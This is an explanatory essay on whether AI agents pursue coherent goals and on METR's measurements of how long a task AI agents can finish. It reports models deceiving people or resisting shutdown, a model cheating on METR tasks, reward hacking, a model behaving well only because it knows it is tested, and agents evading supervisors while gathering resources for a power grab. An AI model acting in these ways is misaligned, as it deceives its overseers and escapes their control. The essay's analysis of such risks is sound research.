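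Longer tasks can be more dangerous even if the agent has no goal that outlasts them. If developers reward an agent for the outcome of a year-long project, they reward it for planning a year ahead, and it has that year to gather resources and evade supervisors. The fact that an agent's goal ends with its task is therefore reassuring when the task is a two-day migration, but much less so when the task is running a company.

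Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* treats the capacity to plan and the content of a system's goals as separate requirements, and adds a third, that the system's incentives on the whole favour a takeover. A later essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* argues that the most important motives for safety are about actions, such as an unwillingness to deceive people or resist shutdown. An AI with strange preferences about the far future could still be safe if it reliably refused to do such things, whatever they would achieve. Carlsmith concedes that an AI that also had long-term goals might look for the nearest route to them that its refusals don't rule out.

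Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, also reviewed the apparent motives of misbehaving models. Those that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly seemed to do so for recognisable reasons, such as being helpful or completing the task, or perhaps from a drive to survive. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a strange long-term goal, though he added that this could change quickly. Of the motives he lists, a drive to survive would most clearly extend beyond the task.

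### The "Hot Mess" experiments

Hägele and colleagues used the split between bias and variance, introduced earlier, to find out whether models fail by pursuing wrong goals or by losing the thread. In their coding experiments, each piece of work had to pass a set of automatic tests. If p is the share of runs that pass a given test, then for that test:

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

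Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. For example, suppose three versions of the migration agent each do the job ten times, and the shop checks whether all the customer records arrived and whether the invoices are unchanged.

| Agent | Customer check | Invoice check | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always alters the invoices | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
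| Erratic | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Careful | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The agent that always alters the invoices fails as often as the erratic one, and the measure correctly distinguishes them. But it gives the careful agent the highest incoherence score, even though that agent makes the fewest errors. This is unavoidable with a single pass-or-fail test, because variance divided by error equals the pass rate, p. The measure is therefore most informative for comparing groups of runs with similar amounts of error.

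For multiple-choice questions, the team worked with probabilities, defining bias as the distance from the correct answer to the model's average answer and variance as the average distance from that average to the individual answers. The main results use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, but other definitions gave similar patterns. The larger commercial models could express doubt by spreading probability over several options.

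The work dates from the summer of 2025 and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The models answered science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions about their own attitudes to things like being disconnected. They also attempted each of the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified thirty times, with a one-hour limit per attempt.

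Error-incoherence rose with longer reasoning and action in every setting. This isn't trivially explained by harder problems taking longer and producing more mistakes, because those mistakes can be consistent, and a test that no run passes adds only bias. The researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question, dividing them at the median length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence even though both groups were about equally accurate. This is the strongest result in the paper, but it doesn't show that length causes the incoherence, since a run may be long because the agent has already got lost.

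By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, possibly because a larger reasoning budget leaves more room to backtrack and correct mistakes. The problem may therefore be less long reasoning itself than the kind of run in which a model reasons for unusually long.

The results on model size are mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, which went up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call that trend noisy. It also tended to rise with size on the hardest questions for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models on MMLU.

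In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each model saw the current position and predicted the next step. At test time it took 2,048 steps in a row, building on its own predictions. Larger models ended closer to the minimum, but bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

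The paper also reports an older survey by Sohl-Dickstein. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the second group were asked to judge coherence partly by how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour, which favours simple things. Google serves more purposes now than it did with ten employees, but it is also far better at achieving its goals.

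Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down. They recommend relatively more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

That recommendation comes from dividing a model's bias into two parts. One is the model's departure from its training objective, and the other is the difference between that objective and what the developers meant. The team believes the second part was negligible in its tasks. Where the objective is faulty, they worry that the second part will come to dominate as models improve, because better training removes the other errors but not this one. An agent rewarded for matching totals could become extremely consistent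 at faking them. The forecast of accidents therefore applies to goals that arise by mistake in training, and is much less reassuring about wrong goals that developers reward.

### What the critics dispute

Critics argued that the paper's measure has little to do with what people fear when they speak of a coherent AI. The careful agent in the table and the nearly perfect model in the critique described earlier both show why. So does a strong poker player, who bluffs at random because opponents can exploit a predictable player. If scored against a fixed list of moves, the poker player would show a lot of variance while pursuing the same goal in every hand.

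One reply in the paper's defense is that a model with low bias and some variance is still better to have, since its rare errors won't all push in the same direction. That is a fair point about accidents, but it is less reassuring about a model that behaves well during tests because it knows they are tests. Such a model would show little error of either kind until it had a reason to act, and the experiments include no situation that would give it one.

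Bias also includes errors caused by inability as well as errors caused by wrong goals. A small model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time may not know any chemistry, and a small imitation optimiser that stops in the wrong place is not pursuing a different goal. When bias falls as models grow, part of the fall comes from ordinary learning, so the trend is weak evidence about whether wrong goals are becoming rarer.

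Variance also combines different kinds of failure. Suppose a migration agent changes the invoices in three runs out of ten. In one, the instruction to leave them alone was so far back in the context that it no longer affected the decision. In another, the agent was never given the instruction but could have asked. In the third, it took the instruction into account and judged that a tidy database mattered more. All three count as variance, but only the last is a fault in the agent's values. One proposed test, which Hägele and colleagues did not run, is to repeat the instruction just before the risky step, then offer the agent an easy way to ask, and see which failures remain. Critics who favour this approach suspect that forgetting explains most of the growth in variance with task length, which would make it largely an engineering problem.

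The revised versions of the paper and post qualify some of the original claims. Hägele and colleagues now write "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", and they state that a model can make fewer errors overall while its score on the measure rises. The post calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" and the findings "a piece of evidence" about future failures. The discussion also says that the method needs tasks with a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden or open-ended goals. However, the abstract still predicts that AIs will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The experiments support a narrower prediction, that models like these will fail differently from run to run on long tasks with clear answers.

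### Measuring goal-directedness directly

Other researchers have tried to measure how hard a model works towards its goal, separately from how able it is. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has for the goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

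A score of 1 means that the model does everything it can, even if it does the task badly. In one test, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each as often as it likes, but every measurement is slightly off. Picking blocks at random gives an average tower of 15 cm. Suppose that, given its skill at measuring single blocks, the model could average 17 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

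The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, and most scored below 1 on some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that diligence is a fairly stable trait of a model and distinct from skill. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others when it also had to choose the arrangement.

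So a model can have an ability and not fully use it, even for the goal in its prompt. Low scores may also reflect competing aims. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to give short answers, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. Their method detects only effort towards the stated goal, so an agent with a private goal could score 1 by working hard at its assignment. They also left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions, so the scores describe a type of model that developers have since moved beyond.

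Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, walk through text mazes to a goal square, one move at a time. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions.

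The researchers used the reconstructed maps to check whether the model's wrong moves made sense given its own picture of the maze. On average, 58% of the wrong moves would have been right on the model's own map. In many apparent failures to pursue the goal, the model was therefore mistaken about the maze, which is another reason to be careful about inferring goals from errors alone.

The probes found only weak evidence of plans. The best probe, using activity recorded just before the model began to reason, predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. After the model had reasoned, its next move was easier to predict, with 66% accuracy, but sequences of five or more moves were harder. Replacing the activity in a single layer did not change what the model did, so Arghal and colleagues have not shown that the model acts on the maps and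 plans they found.

One of their mazes contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and when it strayed from the best route, three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned from its training text to treat keys in games as worth having. Nobody had asked for the key, so this was a small pull towards an aim of the model's own, but it still reached the goal square in 98.9% of those runs.

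## How is the length of task an AI can finish measured?

Researchers can test whether an agent finishes long tasks with assignments much closer to paid work than the blocks and mazes they still use to measure goals. METR's time horizon, the best-known result, turns an agent's successes and failures on many tasks into a single length of human working time.

### Tasks, people and agents

METR first collects tasks of very different lengths. The original set, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had 170. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, whose machine-learning research problems take eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps lasting between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. It needed them to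 test models from before 2023, which fail at almost anything longer. Among the longer tasks, a nine-minute one is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster without changing what it does. Software scores all the answers.

Next, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three engineers finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two hours and twenty minutes. The first paper used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

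METR then runs each agent on each task six times, down from about eight in the first paper. Every run counts as either a success or a failure, so where a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at roughly human level. For the RE-Bench problems, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. To catch reward hacking, METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people review before the score is settled.

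### Reading one curve

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, an S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and that probability is one half. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from one hour to two.

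The average slope on METR's original tasks was roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). For an agent with that slope, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. If its 50% horizon is two hours, the curve looks like this:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
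| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are four to one. On this curve it is 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Real agents show a similar gap. In the first paper, their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons and doubled at almost the same rate.

The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about 35 seconds. METR doesn't report that figure because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If two tasks in a hundred had faulty scoring, even an agent that never made a mistake would score below 99%.

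These are hours of human work, not of the agent's running time, and they don't measure how long anyone could safely leave the agent unsupervised. The agent in the table fails half of its two-hour tasks, so a sensible manager would check its work on all of them.

Success also depends heavily on things other than a task's length, so a model doesn't have an even chance on every task at its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

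The people METR times are also new to the particular job. When METR tested agents on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer two hours might therefore take an experienced colleague only seven to 24 minutes. The agents performed as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. An employer who takes "two hours" to mean two hours of an established employee's work will overestimate what the agents can do.

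### Three versions and their doubling times

To find the trend, METR plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The first paper, from March 2025, gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for models from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Over that period the horizon grew from two seconds to 110 minutes, or nearly twelve doublings.

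METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. It had 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 of them were eight hours or longer, up from 14. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute. For models released since 2023, the new version gave a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months. METR's comparison of the two versions shows how much depends on where the line starts:

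| Start of the trend | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row's 196 days differs from the paper's 207 because METR had since added more models. The row's version 1.1 figure relies on the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest.

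In the second row, most of the models are the same in both columns, so the difference comes mainly from the tasks. The new task set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. That is a reason to give little weight to a change of about a month in the doubling time, particularly since 131 days lies just inside the first version's confidence interval.

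By then METR was running out of difficult tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* explains that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken contractors eight hours or less. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The third version followed on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's assessment of the newest public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks that call for judgment. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the technology news outlet The Information as reporting that the doubling time is now about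 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Growth has clearly been faster since 2024 than it was over the whole period from 2019, but the three headline doubling times of seven, 4.3 and 3.6 months don't show a further acceleration during 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days that version 1.1 gave for models since 2024 and almost exactly what the first version gave for the same period. The first paper's main figure was seven months, although some news reports give four months as the doubling time on the original chart. Four months was closer to METR's tentative estimate for 2024.

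Forecasts still depend heavily on the doubling rate. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold. In its first paper, METR extended the trend and expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon is one working week in the autumn of 2026, two more doublings at the latest rate would bring it to about one working month in the first half of 2027.

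### Too few long tasks

A curve can locate the 50% point only if the agent fails often enough on the longest tasks, which became a problem in early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released that February, solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that interval spans about 13 months of progress.

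Longer tasks should narrow the interval, but they are expensive to build and even more expensive to time. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1 and estimated the rest. The first version had timings for six of its 14, so the larger set relied more on estimates at the lengths that mattered most for new models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no valid timing for 29% of all 228 tasks.

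Cotra, who works at METR, suspects that measuring AIs by the length of task they can finish may stop working for very long tasks. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the exact state of the code, but a team will often finish a month of software work sooner than one person would. Many projects that take a person months may be collections of shorter tasks. If so, an agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might, with good records and some way of dividing up the job, make progress on projects of any size, and the ability to do longer tasks would add little. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because somebody has to divide the project up well, and that can itself take months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead.

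### How much do errors in the human times matter?

Errors in the human task times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when it is based on only a few attempts or none. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data after the November update and accounted for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But if METR's timings were all off in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

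If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles too. On a logarithmic scale, the line moves up but its slope stays the same, so the trend doesn't change. The horizon is growing so quickly that even a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress at the latest rate. An error of that size is serious when judging whether a particular model can carry out a particular plan, but small when estimating the year in which models will be able to.

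The timings also leave out people who gave up or got the wrong answer. In the first paper, only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Those who succeed are probably faster than average, so the tasks may be harder than their official lengths suggest. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR ignores failed attempts in its main estimates because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models.

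A timing error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, so that tasks it timed at ten hours would take an ordinary professional 20 hours, while its ten-minute tasks were timed correctly. If models went from ten minutes to ten hours in 30 months by METR's timings, the task length they can finish would appear to have doubled 5.9 times, or once every 5.1 months. It would actually have doubled 6.9 times, or once every 4.3 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data.

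Something similar may already have happened on SWE-bench Verified. Its task lengths are estimates of how long an engineer who knows the code would need, and METR suspects these estimates are too low, especially for the easier tasks. That would exaggerate the difference in length between easy and hard tasks, making horizons appear to grow faster. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

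Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes people. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks and allowed the relationship to curve, in the same way for every model. The curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line did. It is oddly flat in one stretch, where tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

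GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, near the bottom of that flat stretch, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 may have come from models moving through a range where gains were easier. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth has been exponential, but their result makes it risky to treat each doubling as an equal gain in ability, as people tend to do when they extend the trend to longer tasks.

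### Other kinds of work

The measurements so far cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025 METR applied the same approach to nine existing benchmarks, some in quite different fields. Only overall scores are available for many of these, so METR assumed the usual slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce each score. The results are rough and cover models from early 2025 or before.

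Horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and they doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. At one doubling every four months, a fiftyfold increase takes nearly two years, which matches METR's estimate of how far behind computer use was. Part of the gap may have come from clumsy tools, since 75% of the failures examined on one of these benchmarks were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

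On some benchmarks the measure doesn't work, because a task's length has little to do with its difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that slow decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but the model had only found a few relevant moments in a long recording, which is very different from doing 16 hours of connected work. The price of a freelance programming job also didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

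METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so one model may finish tasks that take a working week in one field but only tasks that take a few minutes in another. It also says that how soon AI can automate a whole field will probably depend on the skills AI acquires last. The same should hold for a plan to take power, which might need hacking, persuasion and handling money. METR's tasks cover hacking well but include almost no persuasion or handling of money.

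## Has task length grown smoothly or in jumps?

METR's time horizons lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but a line fitted over several years can pass through sudden jumps as easily as through steady growth. If horizons rise steadily, people will deal with agents that can pursue a bad goal for a day before any can do so for a month, but if they jump, the first agent able to carry out a long plan could arrive with few weaker ones before it.

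A new model's task horizon counts as a jump only if it is well above the trend for its release date, the gap exceeds the measurement error, and later models hold the higher level. The last condition rules out flukes, since after a fluke the next few models would fall back to the old trend.

### The record, model by model

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces the values in METR's data file for models since November 2025 and gives rounder figures for 2024. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's results for the leading models of mid-2025. The last row gives the figure from The Information mentioned earlier.

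| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of the time | early 2024 | about 4 min | – |
| Best models of the time | late 2024 | 15–30 min | – |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Apr 2025 | 1 h 32 min | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Jul 2025 | 1 h 50 min | – |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Aug 2025 | 2 h 17 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Nov 2025 | 4.9 h | 2.7–10.4 h |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Dec 2025 | 5.9 h | 3.3–13.6 h |
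| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Feb 2026 | 12.0 h | 5.3–60.6 h |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Feb 2026 | 6.4 h | 3.9–11.6 h |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Mar 2026 | 5.7 h | 3.1–12.8 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 h | 8.5–55.1 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | tested by Jun 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 h | no robust estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | by Sep 2026 | about a working week | – |

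The horizon doubled about eight times in the little over two years between early 2024 and Mythos Preview. Some of the unevenness in that growth comes from how METR collects the data. The figures for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 use its first task set, and switching to the second set raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, to roughly three and a half hours. METR also skips some releases. As of its last page update, in May 2026, it had published no horizon for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7.

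Companies also keep stronger models in-house. According to Metavert, METR judged in the spring of 2026 that the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and that internal ones had probably reached 16 or more. A jump on the public chart may therefore only mark the day a company released a model it was already using.

The entry for GPT-5.6 Sol has three values because the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. That range runs from below Mythos Preview's horizon to fifteen times as long. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

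### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon should have grown over that gap by a factor of

2^(2.5/4.3) ≈ 1.5

which would have taken it from 4.9 hours to about 7.3. The measured figure was 12 hours, a factor of nearly 2.5. On these numbers, Opus 4.6 arrived about three months ahead of schedule.

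The measurement error is large enough to explain this. The interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours when Cotra wrote about it in March, and it is slightly narrower in METR's current file. Both intervals include 7.3 hours. METR also lowered its central estimate from 14.5 hours to 12 after finding a mistake in its curve fitting.

METR observed a step of 1.3 doublings from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, where the trend predicted 0.6, but the excess is well within the error. The interval for Opus 4.5 spans nearly two doublings and the one for Opus 4.6 about three and a half. If the two errors were independent, the step would have a standard error of roughly one doubling, and Opus 4.6 would have needed a horizon of about 30 hours to exceed the trend by two standard errors. The real threshold is somewhat lower, because both models attempted the same tasks and some of the errors cancel.

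The timing of the jump also depends on which success rate is used. At 80% success, the horizon rose from 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, a factor of 1.4, which is almost exactly on trend. The big jump at 80% came two months later, when Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours. At 50% success, the jump came at Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview's horizon was only 1.45 times as long as Opus 4.6's, close to the trend's factor of about 1.4.

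Cotra also raised her forecast after Opus 4.6. On 14 January 2026, her median prediction for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. By 5 March, she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and her new guess was over 100 hours.

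Her January forecast could have failed even if task length had grown smoothly. If the horizon starts at Opus 4.5's level and doubles every 4.3 months, it reaches about 40 hours by the end of 2026, or about 107 hours with the 89-day doubling time that METR's second version gave for models since 2024. The forecast went wrong mainly because she gave too much weight to the slower years before 2024. The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, a working week, is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess.

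### One line, or a bend in 2024?

For much of 2025, growth in task length looked like a single exponential with some noise. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach eight-hour horizons by that August, because developers were spending far more on reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, about 1.5 times that of o3, released nearly four months earlier. That is close to the growth expected from the old seven-month doubling time. Greenblatt noted that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps.

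He also found that the doubling time was shortening, from around 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether such a change is real. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data from each of four measures of progress, including METR's horizons. They checked how well each curve predicted the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than comparing how well the curves fit the full data, because a flexible curve can fit noise but will then predict badly.

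Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines predicted them best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. The best account of 2024 is therefore that progress jumped and also became faster. Epoch AI found a similar increase in speed in a separate calculation. Its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

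The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each puzzle and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and training is easiest. The acceleration may therefore reflect progress in those fields more than in AI generally. This matters because a plan to gain power may also depend on persuading people, an ability that may not have improved as quickly. A later section considers whether training caused the acceleration.

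### Equal ratios are not equal gains

All of this treats a doubling as the same amount of progress wherever it happens. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026 with item-response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In their main model, an AI with ability α attempts a task of difficulty θ, and its chance of success p follows

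log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

where β is the same for every AI. They estimate θ from the results on each task and then ask how it rises with the time people take, which is how they found the nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes described earlier.

Steady progress in ability can look like a jump in task length where difficulty rises slowly with length. Suppose difficulty rises by half a point between three and 30 minutes, and by three points between 30 minutes and five hours. A series of models that gains one point of ability a year will take six months to cover the first tenfold increase in length and three years to cover the second. A chart of their time horizons will show a jump followed by a slowdown.

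The acceleration since 2024 should show up in ability as well as in METR's horizons, so it probably wasn't just an effect of the leading models crossing the flat stretch at about that time. The researchers' estimates of ability, rescaled to fit METR's chart, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's straight-line method cuts across the flat stretch, so its figures behave more like a measure of ability than like true task lengths. The correction mostly affects models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the correction doesn't settle anything about Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview.

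The finding is more worrying for the future. The longest METR tasks in this data take about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that. If week-long tasks are only slightly harder for AI than day-long ones, a small gain in ability could take a model from completing day-long tasks to completing week-long ones. This would be a jump for the argument about danger, because that argument depends on whether an agent can complete a long plan, however small the improvement that made it able to.

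### The Mythos question

Claude Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a single-model jump. Anthropic tracks its models with AECI, its own version of Epoch's index, built partly from internal benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the release, estimates from Anthropic's graph that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At the earlier pace, that eight-point gain would have taken roughly six months, but it took two.

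How much growth appears to have accelerated depends on where one splits the trend line. In Anthropic's own calculation, which splits it at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If the split is one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The larger figure reflects little more than one release, because it relies on a slope fitted over only two months.

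METR published more data in November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company with access to results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

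Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models released to staff since Mythos are too capable for Mythos to have been a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. He concedes that one can argue for that pattern from the public models alone.

That rules out a jump with no change in slope, but not a jump combined with a steeper slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph in several ways and finds that a step at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, matches the points quite well. If the faster growth starts ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to start using the model, the multiple is 1.69. The main reason to believe in the step is that Mythos Preview is so much better than Opus 4.7. If faster research alone had produced Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7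 should have benefited too, unless Anthropic gave it much less computing power.

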